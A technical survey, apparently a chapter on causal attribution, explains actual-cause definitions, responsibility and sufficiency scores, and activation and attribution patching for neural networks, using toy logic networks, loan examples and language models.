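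Crediting an input that the network doesn't read is correct if the question is how changes in the world affect the output. Suppose a lender's network reads an applicant's cashflow but not their expenses. An applicant who spends less will have a better cashflow and therefore a different score, so advice based only on what the network reads would leave out a way for the applicant to change their score. The causal methods include this effect because they describe what happens when the applicant's circumstances change, whereas the marginal average only describes the effect of editing the values on the form.

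Even with a correct causal graph of the inputs, causal Shapley values measure effects on the network's output, which can differ from effects on the real outcome. In the example of predicting drownings from ice cream sales, they would still credit the sales. Only do-Shapley values measure effects on the drownings themselves, and they require a causal model that covers the drownings as well as the inputs.

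Attributing an output to its origin also does not show where to intervene. If u were 0 and x1 were 3, causal integrated gradients would give x2 an attribution of 0, because x2 only passes on what it receives. But forcing x2 to 0 would remove the whole output. In a cell, a drug that blocks the later gene could stop the response even though that gene's attribution is 0.

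## Actual causes of a single output

A rejected loan applicant may want to know which facts about them led to the rejection, not how much each one counted. Under the simple "but-for" test that lawyers use, A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

An input to a network passes this but-for test if changing it alone would have changed the output. When both inputs are 1, each passes the test for AND and XOR. Neither passes for OR, because the output stays at 1 when only one input changes, so the test identifies no cause of OR's output.

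*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example of the same failure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's aim was just as good and his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

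Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables in X really have the values x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. Some other values for X would undo the outcome, if necessary while somebody holds certain other variables at their actual values.
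3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too.

The second condition solves the problem of the bottle if the model has a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we cancel it, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed.

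In the test networks, if the model contains only the inputs and the output, holding variables fixed makes no difference, because an input that nobody changes keeps its value anyway. The actual causes are then the smallest sets of inputs whose change alters the output:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | the pair | x1 | x2 | x1; x2 |
| OR | x1; x2 | x2 | x1 | the pair |
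| XOR | x1; x2 | x1; x2 | x1; x2 | x1; x2 |

A semicolon separates two causes, and changing either one alone changes the output. For OR at (1, 1), the only cause is the pair of inputs, and Halpern calls each input "part of a cause".

The older versions of the definition let the other variables take values they did not actually have. If x2 were 0, OR's output would depend on x1, so under those versions each input is a cause by itself. Halpern sees merit in both answers, because the old one matches the way people talk and the new one distinguishes OR from AND. He knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can at best show that a definition is useful.

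The result for OR changes if the hidden neuron counts as a variable. The full network computes y = x1 + x2 − h, and h is 1 at (1, 1). Holding h at 1 and setting x1 to 0 gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so x1 = 1 becomes a cause by itself. In the equivalent network y = 1 − g, with g = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), g is 0 at (1, 1) and stays 0 when x1 is set to 0, so only the pair is a cause. The actual causes of an output can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function.

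Halpern finds the same effect in a model of a forest fire and defends it, because someone who includes a mechanism in a model presumably cares about that mechanism. For attribution to inputs, this effect is a good reason to eliminate the hidden neurons by substitution first.

### Degrees of responsibility

A definition that only sorts inputs into causes and non-causes loses some useful distinctions. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare a candidate who wins an election 11–0 with one who wins 6–5. Under the 2001 definition, every vote for the winner is a cause in both elections, but each vote seems to matter more in the second. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

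1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each has 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has 0.

In the OR network at (1, 1), changing x2 to 0 makes the output depend on x1, so k is 1 and each input has a responsibility of 1/2. In AND and XOR, each input has a responsibility of 1. With baseline (0, 0), each input's Shapley value is 1/2 for AND and OR and 0 for XOR, so the two measures agree only on OR. Responsibilities don't have to sum to a fixed total, and they have no sign.

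They also do not reflect how strongly an input acts. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a vote in which one voter controls a large block of votes. If that voter is allowed to split the block, a second voter on the same side has a responsibility of 1/2, even if the first controls 1,000 votes and the second only one. The result depends on which alternatives the model allows.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. This is one reason to use it to explain a result to people, but it is not evidence about networks in particular.

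The definition of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. When they are not, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is roughly a person's expected responsibility given what that person knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and none of them knows which one has the only live bullets, the one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

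### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl had earlier proposed two probabilities that describe different ways of being a cause. For x1 = 1 and the output y = 1 they are

necessity = P(y would be 0 if x1 were 0, given that x1 = 1 and y = 1)

sufficiency = P(y would be 1 if x1 were 1, given that x1 = 0 and y = 0)

Necessity looks at cases where the input and the output are both present and removes the input. Sufficiency looks at cases where both are absent and adds the input. With two fair coins as inputs, the test networks give:

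| | Necessity | Sufficiency | Average effect of changing x1 from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the average effect, the two probabilities together tell all three networks apart.

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) turned these probabilities into scores for automated decisions. Users can restrict a score to people who share certain attributes. In an example based on German credit data, one applicant, Maeve, was refused a loan. The purpose of her loan had a sufficiency score of 28%, meaning that she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Another applicant, Irrfan, was accepted. His credit history had a necessity score of 53%, meaning that he would have had a 53% chance of refusal if his credit history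 had been worse.

Galhotra and colleagues point out that Pearl's do() cannot express such scores. It can express the approval rate if everybody chose to repay over 24 months, but not the rate among the rejected applicants if they had chosen this, since that depends on the decision they actually received. They therefore assume a causal diagram and work out when ordinary data can determine or at least bound the scores. This is necessary when one attribute affects another. If the inputs don't affect each other and the network is available, it is enough to change the input for each rejected applicant and run the network again.

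A score between 0 and 1 reflects what the user has not fixed. If the user also fixes all the other inputs, and the inputs don't cause one another, the necessity score can only be 0 or 1 and gives the same result as the but-for test. For OR at (1, 1), the score is 0 because changing either input alone leaves the output at 1.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use the same two words for different quantities:

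sufficiency = P(output is y, given that the condition holds)

necessity = P(condition holds, given that the output is y)

They compare these to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts the output from the condition. For x1 = 1 in OR, sufficiency is 1 as before, but necessity is 2/3, because x1 is 1 in two of the three cases where the output is 1. Pearl's necessity is lower because it also requires that the output would be 0 if x1 were 0.

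Whether these quantities are causal depends on the distribution used to compute them. In ordinary data, a copy of x1 that the model ignores would score as well as x1. Watson and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by replacing chosen inputs and running the model.

The LENS algorithm searches the possible sets of inputs from small to large. It keeps each set whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, unless a subset already does. It then calculates how much of the outcome the kept sets together account for. The paper that introduced LENS also shows that, for a yes-or-no output, the value v(S) in the Shapley formula is a sufficiency in the same sense. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding an input raises the sufficiency of a set, while LENS returns the sufficient sets.

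A network for classifying film reviews misclassified "read book forget movie" as positive. Watson and colleagues tested which words caused this by replacing them with the neutral word "plate". Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough for a positive result, and replacing any one of the three made it negative, so the three words acted much like the inputs to an AND gate. They chose "plate" because the usual placeholder for an unknown word produced a positive prediction by itself. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much here as it does for integrated gradients.

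Anchors, a 2018 method, looks for one rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. In a test on 100 credit cases, it fell short of a sufficiency threshold of 0.9 in 14 cases, and LENS in none. LENS also found sets with higher sufficiency than SHAP's top-ranked features. Both results are expected, since LENS checks every set for sufficiency. But the comparison with SHAP shows that the highest-ranked inputs need not form a sufficient set.

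### Sets that guarantee the output

An actual cause is a smallest set of inputs whose change would undo the output. A smallest sufficient set is one whose actual values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. On the test networks at (1, 1) the two are opposites:

| | Actual causes | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| AND | x1; x2 | the pair |
| OR | the pair | x1; x2 |
| XOR | x1; x2 | the pair |

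Someone needs the first column to change the output and the second to keep it the same. Sander Beckers argued in 2022 that explanations of a model should guide action. He defined sufficient and counterfactual explanations for causal models and used them to define actual causation.

The method called ICECREAM, from Oesterle, Blöbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, searches for sufficient sets. They motivate it with a credit application for which SHAP ranked the loan's purpose, the housing situation and personal status highest. The ranking did not show which combination of features produced the high-risk prediction, or how many it took. ICECREAM gives each set C of variables the score

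1 − log P(y | do(C)) / log P(y)

where do(C) sets the variables in C to their actual values. The score is 1 if this guarantees the output y, 0 if it leaves the probability of y unchanged, and negative if it makes y less likely.

Oesterle and colleagues illustrate the score with a computer system that fails only if both its components fail (a logical AND). The first component fails 10% of the time and the second 80%, so the system fails 8% of the time. When the system fails, the first component scores 0.9, because forcing it to fail raises the probability of a system failure from 8% to 80%. The second scores 0.1, because forcing it to fail raises that probability only to 10%. The but-for test treats the two components alike, since repairing either would have prevented the failure. The scores differ because the first component fails less often. Oesterle and colleagues intend this difference,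 since people usually find the unusual factor more informative.

ICECREAM tries sets of inputs in order of size and stops at the first size where some set reaches the threshold. At (1, 1), with fair coins as inputs, it returns x1 and x2 separately for OR, and the pair for AND and XOR. Changing an output requires changing at least one input in every set that fully explains it. For example, changing x1 alone in OR leaves the output at 1, because x2 also fully explains it. Even changing an input in every such set may not change the output.

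Similarly, if a dog's face and its tail would each be enough for an image to get the label "dog", covering only one of them leaves the label unchanged. Hana Chockler, David Kelly and Daniel Kroening published a method in 2025 for finding multiple explanations of one image. Strobel and colleagues describe it as computing several actual causes by querying the classifier repeatedly and assuming that the features are independent. That assumption is much safer for pixels than for facts about a loan applicant.

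### Computing every actual cause

In August 2026 Strobel and colleagues presented an algorithm that finds all the actual causes of a network's output when its inputs influence one another. It requires yes-or-no inputs and a known causal model of them. In their loan example the model is

expenses = income ⊕ u3

cashflow = (expenses AND NOT income) ⊕ u2

exposure = (cashflow AND NOT guarantor) ⊕ u4

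The variables stand for high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and having a guarantor. The sign ⊕ means XOR, so a background variable of 1 reverses the rule for that applicant. The network takes all five features as input and outputs a risk score.

The applicant from the earlier example has a score of 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. This person has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The high-risk label has two actual causes. One is high expenses, since without them the score would be 0.41. The other is negative cashflow, but removing it lowers the score below 0.5 only if unsecured exposure stays at its actual value.

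A direct search would try every possible set of causes and, for each, every choice of which other variables to hold fixed. Each variable is then either part of the cause, held fixed, or free to follow its equation, so n variables give about 3ⁿ combinations. The algorithm of Strobel and colleagues checks many combinations at once:

1. It takes a candidate set, starting with single variables, and reverses their values. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found.
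2. It leaves open whether each other variable is fixed or free, and gives that variable a range that covers both possibilities.
3. It passes these ranges through the causal model and then through the network, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the score.
4. If the whole range is on the high-risk side, it rejects all these combinations together. If the whole range is on the low-risk side, the candidate is a cause.
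5. If the range crosses the threshold, it picks one open variable, treats "fixed" and "free" as separate cases, and repeats the calculation for each.

The ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. In the OR network, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then s lies between 0 and 2 and h between 0 and 1. The method would put y = s − h between −1 and 2, although y lies between 0 and 1. Ranges that are too wide slow the algorithm down but don't produce wrong answers. For high income in the loan example, the first range was 0.08 to 1.00. After the algorithm split it into four cases, the range for each was entirely above 0.5, so high income alone was not a cause.

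Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on random causal graphs with trained networks, allowing 180 seconds per case. It finished every case with up to 28 variables. Those with 28 have about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations and took a median of 34.5 seconds. It ran out of time on a third of the cases with 30 variables and all of those with 34. Direct search worked with 20 variables but not 22. In a separate test with 10 variables, the size of the network made little difference, even with 8,160 hidden neurons, so the main obstacle is the number of inputs.

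### Impossible combinations of inputs

The causal model can change which features count as causes. A second applicant has no high income and no negative cashflow, but does have high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. If we treat the features as independent, the high-risk label has three causes: each pair of features from income, expenses and exposure. With the causal model, it has only two: the lack of a high income by itself, and the pair of expenses and exposure.

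Income is a cause by itself because changing it also changes other features. The model's rule is that high income leads to high expenses. This applicant has high expenses without a high income, so u3 is 1, which reverses the rule, so a high income would oddly give this applicant low expenses. Just as oddly, the first applicant would acquire unsecured exposure by getting rid of the negative cashflow. An equation such as "expenses = income OR u3" would also allow for exceptions, but it would keep the second applicant's expenses high, and income might then no longer be a cause by itself.

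The case study uses a better-founded causal model, taken from the regulations of the United States' food-assistance programme. The government checks a sample of households in the programme for mistakes in their benefits, and Strobel and colleagues trained a network to predict which households had mistakes. Ten of the network's 20 inputs follow from the other ten by explicit rules. For example, a household passes the gross-income test if its gross income is low or if it has an elderly or disabled member.

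For the households that the network flagged, the algorithm found a median of 23 causes, or 50 when it ignored the rules. Strobel and colleagues call 14.9% of the 1,118 causes found without the rules spurious, because changing those inputs no longer removes the flag once the dependent inputs adjust. The flagged households had only 11 distinct profiles. The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common of "error" and "no error". Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages describe this model and may be quite different elsewhere.

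The case study's use of "spurious" also implies a stricter test for causes than the adopted definition does. The definition allows any of the other inputs to be held at their actual values. Holding all of them gives the network exactly the same input as ignoring the rules does, so every one of the 1,118 sets meets the definition's second condition. Those that are not actual causes fail only because they contain a smaller set that also meets it. By the case study's standard, the first loan applicant's negative cashflow would be spurious too, since changing it changes the output only if exposure stays fixed.

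The stricter standard makes more sense for advising people, because a household can't change its income and keep the old result of the income test. Halpern discusses similar cases, such as a train that fails to take the left-hand track although the switch points left, and suggests disregarding situations that are less normal than what really happened. Somebody then has to decide what is normal. For the food-assistance data, requiring the inputs to obey the regulations would be enough, but few data sets come with such regulations.

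### Thresholds, alternatives and long lists

Exact methods are unlikely to scale to large inputs. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Watson and colleagues say that LENS can't handle images without substantial preparation. They see this limit partly as an advantage, because people struggle with explanations that have many parts. They recommend first grouping the inputs into a few meaningful units, which for their spam filter were parts of an email such as the sender and the subject line. Grouping makes the search possible, but it can't show which word in the subject line mattered.

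Actual causes are also defined for a definite outcome, but most networks produce a continuous score, so the causes depend on where the cut-off is set. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Likewise, if the bank in the loan example set its threshold at 0.4, high expenses would no longer be a cause by themselves, because removing them lowers the score only to 0.41.

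Watson and colleagues defend cut-offs by arguing that an explanation always compares what happened with some alternative. For example, a loan applicant wants to know why their credit score was below 700, not why it had its exact value. This argument is convincing when a decision depends on the cut-off, as it does for a loan, but less convincing for the price of a house, where any cut-off would be arbitrary.

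Whether a continuous input is a cause depends on which other values it could have had. In the OR network at (1, 1), x1 is not a cause by itself if it can only be 0 or 1. If it can also be −1, setting it to −1 makes both s and the output 0, so x1 is a cause by itself. Galhotra and colleagues sort continuous values into bins, which settles the possible values by convention. Strobel and colleagues leave continuous inputs to future work because users would first have to specify which changes are permitted and what makes one cause smaller than another.

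In the random tests, 68.7% of the completed cases had more than one smallest cause, and 29.6% had at least 15. Among graphs with 28 variables in two unconnected parts, the average was 11,118. About 40% of the causes in the main test involved more than eight variables. Another 18.3% of cases had no cause, because no change to the inputs moved the output by more than 0.3, the threshold for a different outcome.

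An auditor checking for any way a decision depends on race would want the complete list of causes, since a single reported cause could leave out the one that involves race. A rejected applicant would probably prefer one or two changes they can make. Strobel and colleagues let users exclude variables that nobody can change from the candidate causes, and LENS can rank sets by how difficult the change is. Both methods require someone to specify what the person can change and how difficult each change would be.

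## Effects that pass through hidden neurons

The average causal effect of an input doesn't show which hidden neurons the effect passes through, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the hidden neurons from the causal model before calculating it. To trace the effect, we need the full causal model, where each hidden neuron is a variable we can set.

In the XOR network, y = x1 + x2 − 2h, so x1 affects the output both directly and through h. At (1, 1), h is 1 and the output is 0. Now set x1 to 0:

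- Total effect: h follows its equation and drops to 0. The output is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, a change of +1.
- Direct effect: somebody freezes h at 1. The output is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, a change of −1.
- Effect through h: x1 stays at 1, but h takes the value 0 that it would have had after the change. The output is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, a change of +2.

The same calculation for all three networks gives:

| | Total effect | Direct effect | Effect through h |
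|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| XOR | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The output neuron computes a weighted sum, so an input's direct effect and its effect through h don't interact, and they add up to its total effect. In OR, the total effect of x1 at (1, 1) is zero because these two effects cancel.

These numbers depend on how the network is wired, just as actual causes do when hidden neurons count as variables. In the equivalent network for OR, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), both routes have zero effect. Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement for attribution to inputs, but it can't apply to questions about hidden neurons. Freezing a neuron can also put the network into a state that no input produces. For example, the XOR network outputs −1 or 2 on binary inputs only when someone intervenes on h.

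### Scores for hidden neurons

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, score a hidden neuron z by its average gradient over a chosen set of inputs:

influence of z = average of ∂y/∂z

If the set contains one picture, this is the gradient for that picture. If the set contains all pictures of chainsaws, this shows which neurons the network generally uses for chainsaws. The output y can also be a difference between two scores. When y was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential group of neurons in one layer mostly responded to the top of the car.

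As a test, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential neurons of a layer and used the reduced network to detect a single class. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws and the reduced one 71%, both with no false alarms. Keeping the most active neurons instead gave 21%. They tried many numbers of neurons and took the best result, so the gain over the full network partly comes from that search. The comparison with the most active neurons is fairer, because that figure is also the best of many tries.

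The influence score does not measure how far the neuron's value moved. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a hidden neuron z = −x whose value is also the output. When x goes from 0 to 1, z and the output both fall from 0 to −1, but the influence of z is +1, which is the correct effect of raising z.

Their alternative, conductance, is the part of integrated gradients that flows through a given neuron. For input i and hidden neuron z it is

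(xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂z) · (∂z/∂xi) dt

along the straight line from baseline to input. Adding this up over all inputs gives the total conductance of z. In XOR, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), ∂y/∂h is always −2, and ∂h/∂x1 is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second. The conductance of h for x1 is therefore −1, while the direct route contributes +1. Integrated gradients reports only their sum, 0.

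The total conductance of h is −2. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proves that applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer itself gives the same number, provided each hidden neuron follows the path it takes as the input moves along its line. Here h rises from 0 to 1 while the output changes by −2 per unit of h, which again gives −2. This method is faster because it doesn't need a separate calculation for every input.

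The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the output difference, but the conductances of a few neurons do not necessarily add up to the effect of removing them. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier to their values for a black image and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for a single gradient multiplied by the neuron's change. DeepLIFT, which lacks implementation invariance, had an average error of 146.

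Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters, groups of neurons that share weights, from an image classifier. Over 100 pictures, the drop in score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.49 with the influence score. The gradient multiplied by the neuron's activation had the highest correlation, 0.92, but they point out that removing one filter at a time favours this measure because the resulting drop is nearly a gradient itself. A more useful result is that removing 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough, on average, to change the network's label, while removing the ten filters with the highest influence scores changed it for only 5 of the 100 pictures.

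### Copying activations between runs

Most recent work on hidden neurons concerns language models, which score every possible next word. These models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. Each layer adds its results to a running vector for each position.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied which neurons and attention heads carry gender bias. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts. Given a sentence about a nurse, for example, a model may prefer "she" to "he" as the next pronoun. To test one head, a researcher replaces "nurse" with a word such as "man", records the head's activation, and copies that activation into a run on the original sentence.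 The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) divides the bias after the copy by the original bias. A ratio of 1 means that changing the word has no effect on the bias through that head.

In the models that Vig and colleagues studied, a small part of the network carried most of the effect, and some components strengthened or weakened the effects of others. Because of these interactions, adding up the effects of single heads can be misleading.

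Researchers now call this copying procedure activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a component n as

L(first prompt, do(n = its value on the second prompt)) − L(first prompt)

where L measures the behaviour of interest, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words. In the XOR network, take (1, 1) as the first input and (0, 1) as the second. Copying h = 0 into the first run raises the output from 0 to 2, which is exactly the effect of +2 that x1 has through h.

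The second input serves as the baseline, so the result depends on which input is chosen. If it were (0, 0), h would again be 0 and the effect would be the same. If it were (1, 1), the effect would be 0. Taking the value from a real run avoids activations that never occur, but it can still produce combinations of activations that never occur, as the output of 2 shows.

### The gradient shortcut and its errors

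Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

(value of n on the second prompt − value of n on the first) · ∂L/∂n on the first prompt

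For h in XOR, attribution patching gives −1 × −2 = +2, which is exact because the output is linear in h. It fails for s = x1 + x2 in the OR network. If we copy s = 0 from the input (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1), the output, s − h, falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient with respect to s is 1 along the direct route and −1 through h. These sum to 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.

Kramár and colleagues found both of the problems in this example in language models. The first is saturation. An attention head gives each position a weight between 0 and 1, and when a weight is close to either end, its gradient is nearly zero even if a larger change would matter a lot. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The second is cancellation, where a direct and an indirect effect nearly offset each other, so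 a small error in one can reduce the estimate to almost zero. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. In the OR example, blocking the route through h gives −2. The true effect is −1, but s no longer looks irrelevant, and exact patching can then check it.

How large the errors are varies a great deal. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimates with exact patching for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and on average they were about twice as large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component. If δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect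 to that activation, then

exact effect = attribution patching + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Estimating the middle term from the component's own non-linear function takes little compute, but it was inaccurate in three families of models. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature was worse than not correcting.

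Zhang and Wang instead compute the term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. They split large changes into several steps and correct each step. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The names task is to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two, and the facts task is to complete a factual statement.

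| | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well in the first two rows. In the third, one large step overshoots, and in the last, even five steps leave most of the error. Like the Taylor estimate of the average causal effect, the method can fail at the corners of a ReLU. In the OR example, the second derivative at s = 2 is 0, so the one-step correction leaves the estimate at 0. Five steps give −0.8, because the last two start below the corner at s = 1, and the gradient on that side is 1.

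A second-order term that is large relative to the estimate can also flag a doubtful result. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components had such errors, so a flag is only a reason to run the exact test.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang correct the estimates using exact measurements instead of derivatives. They noticed that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, so they patch a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for the unmeasured components. They use the rest of their exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with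 using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. For average effects on factual completion, a correction learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error without exact measurements on the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate effects for single components don't guarantee that a group of them will reproduce the behaviour when changed together.

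### Attribution graphs

Another way to handle the non-linear parts of a network is to freeze them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which introduced attribution graphs for language models, takes this approach. The researchers first train a replacement for the MLPs that computes with features, units that are active on few inputs and are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. For a given prompt, the graph then connects the input words, the active features and the scores of possible next words. Error nodes represent what the replacement fails to reproduce.

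The weight of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its linear connection to the target. The method computes this with the attention weights and normalization factors fixed at their actual values for the prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so the edge weight is exact within the frozen model. It measures the direct effect and leaves out any effect that passes through other features.

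In the XOR network, the edges into h correctly divide its input, but they don't predict how h responds to every intervention. At (1, 1), the edges into the output are +1 from x1, +1 from x2 and −2 from h, which sum to the output of 0. The edges into h are +1 and +1, and with the bias of −1 they sum to 1. If somebody sets both inputs to 0, the sum entering h falls by 2, as the edges predict, but h falls by only 1 because a ReLU can't go below 0.

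Freezing the attention weights has a similar drawback. If a word matters because it changes which position a head attends to, the graph has no edge for that effect. It is therefore best to treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model and check it by changing features in that model. Zhang and Wang suggest that their second-order correction could also apply to features, but they leave the extra curvature from the features' own non-linear functions to future work.

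### Testing a hypothesis about the mechanism

Hidden neurons that compute different things can get the same attribution score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell what a neuron computes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds four numbers. One hidden neuron adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the output neuron adds the two sums. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both hidden neurons have the value 7, and integrated gradients gives each a score of 7.

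They regard this as a limit on what one number can express, not as a flaw in integrated gradients. Computing conductance separately for each input would distinguish the neurons, since the first neuron's 7 divides into 3 and 4 from the first two inputs. But it wouldn't establish that the neuron adds its inputs in general, because it describes only one example.

Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to test whether a simple causal model describes what a network is doing. The researcher pairs each variable in the model with a location in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. The researcher takes the activation at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) and puts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network and the simple model give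 the same output for every such swap at every paired location, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

An interchange intervention copies activations in the same way as activation patching, but it compares the new output with a prediction, while patching measures how much the output changes.

A natural hypothesis for the XOR network is that h computes "x1 AND x2" and that the output is "x1 OR x2, but not h". Whether the network implements this logic depends on how precisely we read its output. If we read the exact value, the hypothesis fails, because setting h = 0 in the run on (1, 1) should give 1 but gives 2. If we count any output above 1/2 as 1 and the rest as 0, every possible swap of h agrees with the hypothesis.

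Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify how the meanings of two sentences are related. The sentences contained tricky combinations of "every", "some", "no" and "not". BERT was right 88% of the time, and a simpler recurrent network 46%. They hypothesized that BERT first computes how matching phrases, such as "no bread" and "every book", are related, and then uses that result for the whole sentence.

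No location passed the test for all pairs of examples, so the researchers searched 1,000 examples for the largest group in which every swap agreed with the hypothesis. For almost every type of phrase, they found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in the recurrent network. This is good evidence that BERT partly works this way. But the explanation holds only within those groups, and the researchers chose both the groups and the locations by searching for the best match.

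Probes are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swapping activations had the predicted effect at only a few. A network can hold information that it doesn't use for its answer, and a probe can't show whether the information is used.

### When other components compensate

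A component can matter to the output even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. In OR, for example, the drop in h makes up for the loss of x1. Similarly, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect.

Freezing the later component exposes such compensation. With h held at 1, removing x1 from OR changes the output by −1 instead of 0. But a researcher has to know which component to freeze. One way to look for it is to block the gradient through each layer in turn.

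Sometimes nothing reacts, and a second component was already enough by itself. Suppose two hidden neurons, p and q, are both 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and the output is a logical function of them. Patching only p then gives:

| Output | Copy p = 0 into the first run | Copy p = 1 into the second run |
|---|---|---|
| p AND q | −1 | 0 |
| p OR q | 0 | +1 |
| p XOR q | +1 | +1 |

The first direction tests whether p is necessary, and the second whether it is sufficient. Kramár and colleagues use the first direction but accept the second as equally valid. A researcher who uses only the first direction would wrongly dismiss both neurons in the OR case.

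Patching several components together would reveal the backup, but n components form 2ⁿ groups, which quickly becomes too many to test. Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that a network for classifying reviews as positive or negative was redundant, because they found many influential filters for every review. Removing one filter at a time from that network could easily make each one look unimportant.

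### Matryoshka attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) trains the scores instead of testing every group. The training searches for an order of components such that, for every k, keeping the first k components and patching the rest preserves the model's behaviour as well as possible. The groups are nested like Russian dolls, hence the name.

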